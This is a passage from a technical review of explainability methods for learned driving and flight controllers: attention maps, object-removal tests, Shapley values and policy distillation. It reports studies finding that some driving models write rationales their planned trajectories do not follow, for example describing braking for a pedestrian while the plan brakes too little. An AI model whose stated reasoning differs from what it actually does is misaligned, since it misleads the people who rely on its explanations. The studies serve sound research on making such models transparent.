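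Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the second premise. A network computes its attention weights with trained coefficients, so weights edited by hand for one review do not come from any trained network. The average film review also has 179 words feeding into a single number, so many other combinations of weights can produce the same number, and finding one of them does not make the original explanation false.

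They proposed stricter tests. With all weights set equal, a news classifier scored 0.960 instead of 0.964, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, equal weights lowered the score more, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained complete adversarial networks, which matched the original outputs with different weights, though these weights could not differ as much from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's search. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes one word at a time. On the diabetes records it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversary's and 0.404 with equal ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered.

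Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as an explanation depends on what the explanation must do. Alternative attention maps are not a problem if the explanation only has to be plausible, but they are a warning if it must be faithful. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that a very different map may be a legitimate alternative explanation, but that nobody can tell whether it is without first knowing which explanations are plausible for the data.

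The correlations were measured in recurrent text models, so they don't show how large the problem is in a controller. The arithmetic still applies, since a steering command is also one number computed from many regions, and so does the mixing of information. However, producing the same output is harder in a closed loop. A shift of 0.006 rarely changes how a film review is classified, but a small steering difference repeated at every step can leave the car in a different position. An alternative attention map for a controller would have to produce matching commands in every state the vehicle reaches, which is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary than to weights edited for one frame.

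### Masking what a driving network attends to

Driving researchers had encountered this problem before the dispute began. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from front-camera images by imitating human drivers. The network assigned attention weights to a grid of 200 image cells. Attention did not reduce accuracy. On one dataset, the average test error was 2.44 degrees, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

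The attention maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead, but also much that seemed irrelevant. Kim and Canny attributed this to the attention step having to pass on everything that might matter before later layers identify it. For example, their network put weight on trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. To find the regions that mattered, they grouped the bright areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. By this test, 62% of the blobs in one dataset and 58% in another were spurious. Because the test looks for lost accuracy, it may also discard a region that pulls the steering the wrong way, which someone looking for faults would most want to see.

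In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) ran a much larger version of the test on PlanT 2.0, a planner that also learned by imitation but receives a list of nearby objects instead of an image. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they deleted each object in turn and recorded the change in planned speed and path. An object counted as relevant if its removal changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set these thresholds high because reordering the list alone could change the plan by nearly that much, so the test does not count smaller influences.

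PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of weights each, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tried the last layer alone, a sum over all layers, and a method that multiplies the layers together. No method was best on every measure, and the last layer was the worst throughout. The results for the sum were:

| Road | Relevant objects found, when there was one | Relevant objects found, when there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant, when attention flagged one |
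|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Multi-lane, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single-lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter flagging threshold than the other two, so no single setting achieves all these figures. Attention mostly picked out the vehicle directly ahead, probably because the planner had learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed based on that vehicle. In one intersection scene, attention flagged a car ahead that was already leaving and missed the one crossing the planner's path.

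Other tests give more support to attention weights as explanations. *VLG-Drive* (2026) replaced the most heavily weighted 5% of a planner's image cells with average features, which shifted the planned positions by 0.717 metres. Replacing random cells shifted them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the least weighted 5% shifted them by 0.0009 metres. This fits with Kim and Canny's result because the heavily weighted cells can together contain most of what matters to the planner even if many individual bright spots do not matter.

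Some bright spots appear because the weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when the network needs little information from the image. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) reports that its planner consistently puts weight on the sky, and interprets this as such an "attention sink", not as evidence that the sky affects the driving. Other researchers still read the maps directly. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents attention maps from a reinforcement learning policy as a sign that the policy concentrates on task-relevant objects, and *Latent-WAM* (2026) does much the same for lane markings and drivable areas.

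Removal tests also work without an attention map. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) deleted road users one at a time to test a planner whose software does not expose its attention weights. Deleting those flagged as spurious, which in the example scene stood outside the drivable corridor, changed the plan more on average than deleting those that should influence it (0.056 against 0.041).

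### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write an explanation such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and output a planned trajectory. The explanation is easier to read than a heat map, but like a heat map, it does not explain the decision if the trajectory does not depend on it. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs compute the text and the trajectory separately from shared visual features, partly because generating text is too slow for real-time driving.

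In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning text of four models that use the reasoning stage as an input to the trajectory. They made changes such as "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the trajectory by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning was changed.

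They also checked whether the unedited text matched the trajectory. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's text matched in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. Bends in the road may account for some of the mismatches, since a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right. Together, the two tests distinguish prediction from explanation. AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, even though changing the text's meaning hardly changes the trajectory. Alpamayo-1.5's text influences the trajectory more but predicts its direction poorly.

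The gap matters most in an emergency. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. For most of the inserted pedestrians, two Alpamayo models wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but their planned trajectories usually did not brake hard enough. Even in Alpamayo 1.5's best case, with two seconds to go, 62% of its plans were unsafe. Alpamayo 2 recognised a standing pedestrian in its text about as often as Alpamayo 1.5 (56% of cases against 60%) but braked much less. It ended 7.7 km/h slower than its original plan, compared with 13.0 km/h slower for Alpamayo 1.5. A safety driver reading either model's text would learn that it had detected the pedestrian, but not whether the car would stop in time.

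Theodoridis and colleagues then swapped the texts written with and without the hazard. Seeing the hazard improved safety most, but once it was visible, the matching text also helped. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 five contradictory rationales, including emergency braking and turns in both directions, and saw no effect on its trajectory. But they used a single scene, a car accelerating through a green light, while the other two studies used hundreds. A weak influence of the text that varies from scene to scene would explain all three results.

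*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that models trained without written reasoning planned almost as well as models trained with it, while removing data about the car's own motion and route made planning much worse. This study tested what Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call functional reasoning, which improves performance. They distinguish it from faithful reasoning, which the model follows when it acts. Comparing 200 pairs of outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, they found that trajectories often improved even when the text had not.

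Foutter and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for text that fits the scene, is coherent and matches the action. It responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare altered scenes as a leading existing model. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it, because a network can generate a consistent account and still compute the action in a different way. A reward for consistency could therefore also produce more convincing rationalisations.

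### What removing an input can establish

If deleting one object while keeping everything else fixed changes the command by more than the usual noise, the object affects the command in that state. This is direct causal evidence, which attention weights cannot provide. As with the edited Atari games of Atrey and colleagues, the altered scene should be one that could really occur. A photograph with a black patch does not meet this requirement. Manalu and colleagues came closer by using software that fills in a realistic background and removes shadows and reflections, and by having people rate the results.

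Blocking attention to an input is a weaker intervention than removing it. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) cut the connections between a vision-language model's answer and the words of the question, and accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532. The drop was small because earlier layers had already copied the question's content into neighbouring words, which the model could still use to answer.

These experiments all concern cars or language models. A collision-avoidance network for aircraft would allow the same test, because a simulator can delete one aircraft from the surrounding traffic. An inner-loop flight controller is harder to test this way. An input such as airspeed can't be deleted, so the engineer has to substitute another value, and the result depends on the value chosen. Most of the driving tests examine a single plan, without letting the vehicle move and the policy respond again.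 They therefore don't show whether a large change in the plan would disappear at the next update or a small one would grow.

A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side in the road, each requires braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the policy applies the larger of the two values. Removing either pedestrian leaves the braking at 6, so an experimenter who removes one object at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both brings the braking to zero. To catch every case like this, the experimenter would have to test combinations of objects, and 20 objects have more than a million combinations.

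## Shapley values tested on a learned flight controller

When either of two pedestrians would be enough to make a vehicle brake, removing them one at a time can make both look irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this mistake because they take every combination of inputs into account. They are also in the units of the command, such as degrees of elevator, so engineers can build a control law from them and compare its commands with the controller's actual commands. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) of Delft University of Technology did this for a simulated business jet. The comparison exposed an error that could not be seen in the Shapley values alone.

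### Dividing a command among its inputs

Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit for passing a law.

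For a policy, the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the command. Suppose that all inputs start out hidden and then appear one at a time. Each one changes the command by some amount when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, C ranges over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, and v(C) is the command the policy outputs when it receives only the inputs in C. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

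The pitch-rate formula with a gain of 0.8 is a simple example, assuming the commanded and measured rates both average zero over the flight. When the pilot asks for 5 degrees per second and the aircraft is pitching at 2, the commanded rate contributes −4.0 degrees of elevator and the measured rate contributes +1.6, for a total command of −2.4. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the present command and the average one. Shapley proved that no other division has this property while also treating interchangeable inputs equally, giving nothing to inputs that never matter, and adding each input's values when two games are added together. The proof assumes that v(C) has already been chosen, and choosing it is most of the difficulty in applying the method to a controller.

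Shapley values keep the sign and the gain, which scaled saliency bars lose. For the two controllers with identical saliency maps, a 1-metre deviation would contribute −0.30 under controller A and −0.05 under controller B. Neither Shapley values nor saliency maps show how the vehicle responds.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical. The interceptor drone's 114 inputs form about 2 × 10³⁴ subsets. SHAP, a software package by Lundberg and Lee, therefore estimates the values. It can average over a random sample of orderings of the inputs, or use its kernel method, which feeds the policy many partly hidden inputs and fits a weighted linear formula whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. DeepSHAP, a faster variant for neural networks, compares the present input with a set of background examples, then passes the difference in output back through the layers and divides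 it among the inputs. Saulières notes that people mainly use SHAP to explain classifiers, but engineers can apply it to a policy by computing the values for each state along a flight.

### Different rules with the same Shapley values

In the two-pedestrian example, each pedestrian gets half the credit for the braking, so neither looks irrelevant. But the Shapley values do not show how the two inputs combine.

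Consider a rule that outputs 1, meaning "pull up", only when the aircraft is both low and sinking. Revealing either fact alone leaves the output at 0. In half of the orders "low" comes second and gets the full credit of 1, and in the other half it comes first and gets nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The value for "sinking" is also 0.5. Two quite different rules give the same result:

| Rule | Output with both inputs present | Shapley value of each | Output if one input disappears |
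|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either input is sufficient | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each input adds one half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People naturally interpret a value of 0.5 as it applies in the last row. A pilot who did so would expect a weaker pull-up if the aircraft stopped sinking, but under the first rule there would be no pull-up. The most important part of that rule is that its conditions must hold together, and averaging over orders removes this information.

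### Hiding one flight variable when others move with it

Computing v(C) requires deciding what command the policy would give with some of its inputs missing. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), which uses Shapley values to help distil a readable policy, both point out that a trained policy has no defined output in that case. The usual solution is to fill in the missing inputs with a range of plausible values and average the resulting commands, so the result depends on how one chooses those values.

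For example, angle of attack, α, and pitch angle, θ, are equal in level flight with the wings level. Suppose a policy sets the elevator to 0.5α and ignores θ, both angles average 6 degrees in the recorded flights, and both are now 10. The command is 5 degrees and the average command is 3, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 2 degrees among the inputs.

- The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole record, regardless of the known inputs. It gives all 2 degrees to α and none to θ, which correctly reflects the formula. To get there, it has to query the policy about states such as a pitch of 10 degrees with an angle of attack of 4, which never occur in level flight.
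- The conditional version draws only values that fit the known inputs. A pitch of 10 degrees implies an angle of attack of 10, so revealing either angle determines the command, and each gets 1 degree. The policy receives only realistic states, but θ gets half the credit although the policy never uses it.
- The causal version uses a diagram, supplied by the engineer, of which variables affect which. If the diagram says that pitch determines angle of attack, each angle gets 1 degree. If it says that the elevator moves both and neither affects the other, θ gets nothing.

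The choice between causal and marginal Shapley values therefore depends partly on the aircraft. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) compares the two for a robot that had learned to move a lever. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) point out that the SHAP package offers only approximations that treat inputs as independent, so earlier researchers who applied it to learned agents had made that assumption, usually without saying so. In their 2025 paper, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek prefer the conditional version, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. The marginal version gives no credit to an input that the policy ignores, which helps a designer trace a fault.

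### A controller that keeps learning near the stall

The Delft controller flies a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation. It has an actor and a critic, each with one hidden layer of ten neurons, and a running estimate of how the aircraft responds to its controls. Unlike ordinary controllers, which stop changing after training, it adjusts its coefficients throughout the flight so that it can cope with damage or unfamiliar conditions. Konatala, Milz and colleagues have since tested this general kind of online adaptive control in real flight (*Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, 2024).

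An earlier Delft thesis by van Zijl, *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Transparency of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applied SHAP to the same kind of controller in ordinary flight. The resulting control laws were linear, as expected, since the aircraft responds almost linearly there. In their follow-up, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen tested harder flight conditions. In two tasks, the controller had to follow a pitch-rate command swinging between −5 and +5 degrees per second at airspeeds of 56 and 58 metres per second, just above the aircraft's stall speed of about 55. In a third, it had to follow a similar roll-rate command while the aircraft flew with 13 degrees of sideslip, close to the most the rudder could hold.

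Learning took 500 to 1,000 seconds of simulated flight, compared with about 60 in ordinary conditions. Roughly half of the attempts at the slower pitch task failed. In the faster task, the aircraft stalled several times and recovered. A simple conventional controller recovered about as well, so the recoveries were probably due to the aircraft's natural stability.

SHAP needs a fixed network, but this one kept changing during flight, so the researchers picked a stretch of each flight in which no coefficient varied by more than 10% of the largest coefficient's size. They took the coefficients from the middle of the stretch as representative and ran DeepSHAP with 200 random samples. Plotting each input's Shapley values against the input gave almost perfectly straight lines in all three tasks, even the one with stalls.

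The directions mostly made sense to a control engineer. A higher commanded pitch rate moved the elevator's trailing edge up, and a higher measured pitch rate moved it down, as in the conventional pitch-rate formula. A higher angle of attack also moved it down, which steers the aircraft away from a stall. Many studies would have stopped here, with a simple and physically plausible account of a neural network.

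### Rebuilding the controller from its explanation

If the lines are correct, their slopes are the control law. For the pitch tasks, this gives

δ = δ_trim + c₁q + c₂α + c₃θ + c₄q_c

where δ_trim is the elevator position for steady flight, and c₁ to c₄ are the slopes for the measured pitch rate, angle of attack, pitch angle and commanded pitch rate. The researchers fed the recorded states into this law and compared its commands with those the actor had given.

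| Task | Change in coefficients | Fit of one linear law | Fit after dividing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll rate, 13° of sideslip | 1.9% | Very close | Not tried |
| Pitch rate, 5-second cycle | 7.8% | Right shape, but wrong values except near stall recoveries | Good in 10 pieces |
| Pitch rate, 20-second cycle | 7.2% | Missed a second, faster oscillation in the elevator | Better in 6 pieces, with the oscillation mostly captured |

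For the two pitch tasks, the straight lines did not describe the controller that had flown the aircraft. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen attributed this to the assumption of fixed coefficients. The law fitted best where the coefficients were close to those in the middle of the stretch. When the researchers divided the record and analysed each piece separately, the lines were still nearly straight, but their slopes differed between pieces, especially for angle of attack and pitch angle. In the stall recoveries, some lines also bent slightly at strongly negative pitch rates and at angles of attack above about 12.5 degrees.

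A variation of under 10% can matter for two reasons. First, the limit was relative to the largest coefficient in the network. If that is 4, a coefficient that grows from 0.2 to 0.5 has changed by only 7.5% on this scale, although it is now two and a half times its former size. Second, commands are often small differences between large contributions. If the measured rate contributes +20 degrees and the commanded rate −22, the command is −2. If the second contribution grows by 5%, the command becomes −3.1, which is 55% larger.

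The researchers conclude that SHAP opened the black box and revealed that the controller flies with a simple linear law that it keeps adjusting, much like a continuous form of gain scheduling. This conclusion has considerable merit. The divided analysis reproduces most of the controller's commands, and it shows engineers the shifting slopes, which are real but hard to see in the network. The roll-rate analysis also pointed to a fault in the design. The rudder's response to yaw rate tended to make yawing worse, and the yaw rate was slowly growing in the recording. The reward did not include yaw rate, so the controller was not trained to limit it.

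Their further claim, that changing a linear law is "more optimal" than learning a complex one, goes beyond the evidence, because they did not compare the controller with one that had learned a fixed non-linear law. The lines may also be straight because the hidden neurons apply the tanh function, which is almost linear for small inputs (tanh 0.3 is 0.291). A network like this can therefore produce a nearly linear law even if linearity has no benefit.

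The commanded sideslip was 13 degrees in every sample, so its Shapley value would be zero even if the rudder depended heavily on it. The method replaces an input's value with values from other samples, and here those values were all the same. The researchers took the zero as a sign that the controller had learned to do without the command, but the data cannot show this. Rebuilding the law would not reveal the mistake either, because a constant input does not affect how well the law fits the record.

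Reconstruction is still one of the few tests that a post-hoc explanation can clearly fail. It checks whether one law, fitted across many states, reproduces the network's commands. Adding up the Shapley values for a single state doesn't test the explanation, because they match the network's output by construction. Reconstruction would be a stricter test if the law also had to match a part of the flight not used to fit it, and stricter still if it had to fly the aircraft. The Delft team considered repeating the simulations with the rebuilt law but chose to compare commands for the same states, which is more direct but leaves out the closed loop. In the example of the vehicle whose uncorrected deviation x grows by 10% a step, the true correction might be −0.12x and the rebuilt one −0.08x. Within a metre of the path, the two would never differ by more than 4 centimetres. Yet after 50 steps, the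 true controller would have reduced a 1-metre deviation to 0.36 metres, while the rebuilt one would have let it grow to 2.7 metres.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A Shapley value can also be a correct answer to the wrong question. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining what an agent does, what return it gets as a result, and what return someone would predict. In their example, a car reaches a junction where a sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. At the next junction a sign points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would lead to an equally short route. The conditional version gives these results for the first sign:

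| What the values explain | Without the sign | With the sign | Direction and distance each get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: return actually received | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |

The sign determines the turn, has no effect on the result, and lowers the estimated return. Shapley values computed from the critic of an actor-critic controller explain the estimated return, but not the elevator command or how well the aircraft flies. The Delft study avoided this problem by analysing the actor.

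The theory extends to continuous commands by dividing the policy's average command among the inputs. Beechey and colleagues omit a worked example because it would require estimating how often the agent visits each of infinitely many states. They also prove that, in the conditional version, an input's Shapley values for behaviour average zero over the states the agent visits. To rank the inputs overall, engineers therefore usually average the absolute values, which discards the signs.

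They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms, and that people tend to read more into them than they contain. For example, in their own earlier paper, they accidentally swapped the contributions of the taxi's two coordinates in a simulated taxi task, and still found an interpretation for them by looking at only some of the terms in the sum.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation needed to obtain Shapley values. They train one network to estimate the policy's output when some inputs are missing, and a second to estimate the Shapley values for any state in a single pass. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, where exact values are available, the average squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in a version with 36 inputs and at least 280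 billion states, but nobody can check the accuracy of those estimates.

In an experiment directly relevant to the Delft problem, they trained the explanation alongside an agent that was still learning, and the error jumped whenever the policy changed quickly. The explanation fell behind with one or two updates per policy update, but kept up fairly well with 10 or 50. To explain an adaptive flight controller as it flew, engineers would need to update the explanation in a similar way. Nobody has yet applied the method to continuous states like those of an aircraft, or run user studies of its explanations.

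### Compressors, turbulence and simulated air combat

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), Bezold, Wagner and colleagues trained a policy to run a tool factory's three air compressors. When simulated on a representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They then examined the policy with SHAP, with gradients, and with input sweeps that raised the forecast demand step by step at a fixed pressure.

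SHAP and gradients both ranked air pressure as the most important input. In one set-up, SHAP ranked the state of a compressor second, ahead of the demand forecast, while gradients reversed that order. The sweeps were more informative than either ranking because they showed the output jumping at certain levels of demand, which Bezold and colleagues interpret as the policy switching on another compressor. A bar chart of average importance can't show such thresholds. Their SHAP values also described the sum of the outputs to all compressors, so an input that raised one compressor's output by 0.3 and lowered another's by 0.3 would have had a SHAP value of zero.

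Bezold and colleagues repeated the SHAP analysis on a policy that had trained for only five rounds, and this time the compressor's state ranked first. They conclude that such explanations mean little until a policy performs reasonably well. The result also shows that the values change with what the network has learned, which is more encouraging.

*Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) uses SHAP to train controllers that reduce the drag of a turbulent flow. Their reward is based on SHAP values, which show how much each region of the flow contributes to a prediction such as future wall friction. Computing SHAP at every control step would be too slow, so another network estimates the values. An error in these estimates would do more harm than one in a report for engineers, because the policy could learn to exploit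 it.

Work on simulated air combat has mostly explained agents through their rewards. *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* uses reward decomposition to show an agent's tactical preferences. In a 2025 simulation of a fighter jet that had to reach a target while fighting or evading an enemy, the developers compared the average reward of the action the jet chose with the average rewards of the alternatives. The jet completed more than 80% of its tasks. This comparison can show that firing usually brings a higher reward than turning away, but not which input led the jet to fire. An average can also mislead about a particular moment. Suppose firing brings a reward of 4 in nine situations out of ten and −10 in the tenth, while turning always brings 1. Firing averages 2.6, so it looks better than turning even in the one situation where the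 jet should turn.

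## Policies written as decision trees, programs or formulas

The Delft team tried to rebuild a flight controller's commands from its Shapley values. If the rebuilt control law had matched the network in every state, it could have replaced the network in flight. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should build human-readable models from the start.

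### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The case rests on three premises:

1. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong for some inputs. If it were right for all of them, it could replace the model.
2. When the stakes are high, such errors are unacceptable, because nobody can tell which explanations are the wrong ones.
3. A readable model can usually perform as well as an opaque one.

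If all three hold, engineers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes uses and build readable ones.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even close agreement does not show that they work the same way. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the formula could fit well even if COMPAS ignored race. The same problem affected the conditional Shapley values that gave pitch angle half the credit for a command that never used it.

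However, an explanation can be accurate without imitating the whole policy. For example, it can be true that deleting a particular car changes the planned speed by 3 metres per second. Rudin's first premise therefore counts much more against general accounts of how a network works than against narrow, tested findings.

A misleading explanation can do far more harm to a safety pilot in flight than to an engineer choosing the next experiment. Engineers can also protect the aircraft without any explanation, for instance with a shield that blocks unsafe actions, so the danger of bad explanations is not by itself a reason to prefer readable policies.

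Rudin's argument depends mostly on the claim that interpretable models can perform as well as black boxes, and the evidence comes mainly from prediction problems. Three rules using age, sex and number of past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that many models usually fit a finite dataset with nearly the same accuracy. If this group of models, known as a Rashomon set, is large, it probably contains a readable one.

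*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) finds no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though it accepts that making a model very small almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. The finding is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, while neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images. A pitch-rate controller should be a favourable case because its inputs are airspeed and angle of attack. But the evidence comes from separate predictions, while a controller works in a closed loop, where its actions affect its later inputs.

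### Distilling a network into a tree

A decision tree is a flow chart in which each internal node compares an input with a threshold, such as "height below 500 feet", and each leaf at the end of a path gives an action. The obvious way to get one is to record the states a trained network encounters in flight and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to that data.

Training a decision tree to copy a neural network's actions in the states the network visited usually works badly. If a tree controlling an aircraft agrees with the network on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through 500 steps without a disagreement is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At 50 commands a second, 500 steps last ten seconds. Many disagreements are harmless, but some take the aircraft into states the network never visited, where the tree has no training examples and is more likely to be wrong again.

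An earlier method, DAgger, fixes the missing examples by letting the tree fly and asking the network what it would have done. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it to create VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to a sample of the records, drawn so that critical states appear more often.
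3. Run the tree, and label every state it reaches with the network's action.
4. Add these records to the old ones and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The sampling in the second step is VIPER's addition. It draws each state in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected return if the network chooses the action, and the minimum is the expected return after the worst available action. If three elevator commands at cruising height are worth 50, 49 and 48, the state has a weight of 2. If the same commands just above the runway are worth 50, 20 and 0, the weight is 50, so that state appears 25 times as often. The tree then uses more of its limited number of nodes where a mistake is expensive.

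Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why counting the states where a policy disagrees with the network is misleading. In their example, the states form a line. A policy that always moves left agrees with the network in all but one state but earns nothing, while one that always moves right disagrees in all but one state and earns almost the full return.

In tests on the video game Pong, VIPER's trees received the position and motion of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. The smallest VIPER tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, the figures were 127 and 3,459. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) identifies the more basic problem that a distilled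 tree performs poorly if it cannot approximate the network well. Imitating the network would not find a different strategy that might suit a tree better.

In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then combined the tree with the game's equations and used a solver to search for any permitted starting state from which the tree would lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, though it may have had other faults that nobody could check for. By reading the tree, they found a region where it chose a plainly poor action, and they added one node to correct it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

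Distillation had introduced a fault that did not show up in 50 perfect games. The fault could be found and repaired because the policy was a tree; a neural network would have been very hard to edit in this way. The proof required exact equations for the game, and the equations for an aircraft are always approximate.

A proof can also reveal that the task was badly specified. On the cart-pole task, where a moving cart balances a pole, both the network and a distilled tree achieved perfect scores, but neither was stable in the control engineer's sense, because the reward required only that the pole stay up, not that it settle. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to distil a conventional controller instead, and the proof covered only small deviations in an approximate model.

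### Searching for a program with a network as guide

A program can do things a simple tree can't, such as add up past errors. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The designer first writes a sketch, a template that limits the search to certain kinds of program. Their sketch allows if-then-else conditions that choose between PID controllers, which are standard in industry and base their output on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The search has to find the conditions and the coefficients.

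Searching by reward alone is difficult because a tiny change to a program can make the car crash instead of completing a lap. Verma and colleagues therefore train a network first and look for a program whose outputs are close to the network's. They list programs similar to the current one, tune the coefficients of each, and keep the one that best matches the network. Then they drive a lap with that program, record what the network would have done in the states it reached, and repeat the process until the reward stops improving. As in DAgger, the recorded examples cover states that the program reaches through its own mistakes.

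One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. In ordinary notation it is

u = 3.97e + 0.01Σe + 48.79(r_previous − r)

Here r is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, e is the target engine speed minus r, and Σe is the sum of the last five values of e. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, where position runs from −1 to 1, and 0.40 otherwise. At a steady engine speed of 0.42, u is about +0.08 within that central band and −0.08 elsewhere, so the car speeds up only when it is well centred. The program uses two of the 29 available sensors, and anyone who knows PID control can follow it.

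| Measure | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Spread of steering commands, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Spread of steering commands, harder track | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance before crashing with sensor faults, easier track | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| Distance before crashing with sensor faults, harder track | 71 m | 1,477 m |
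| Races completed on unfamiliar tracks | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

For the sensor test, the researchers blocked the engine-speed and position sensors with a probability of 50%. They chose these two because the programs depend on them, so the test did not favour the programs.

The programs were 13% and 45% slower than the network. A slower car has more time to recover from an error, which may explain part of the programs' advantage on unfamiliar tracks. The steering comparison also favors the programs, because the network's reward covered speed, angle and position but did not penalize abrupt steering, as designers of flight controllers commonly do.

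With either the sketch or the new examples from each lap removed, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish a lap. Without the network, the search found a program that took 127 seconds on the easier track and none that worked on the harder one. But programs made only of PID controllers, with no conditions, took 61.6 seconds on the easier track and 165.1 on the harder one, almost as fast as the full method. The search mostly tuned a kind of controller that engineers already understood. This is a sensible way to get a readable policy, but someone has to know the right form in advance.
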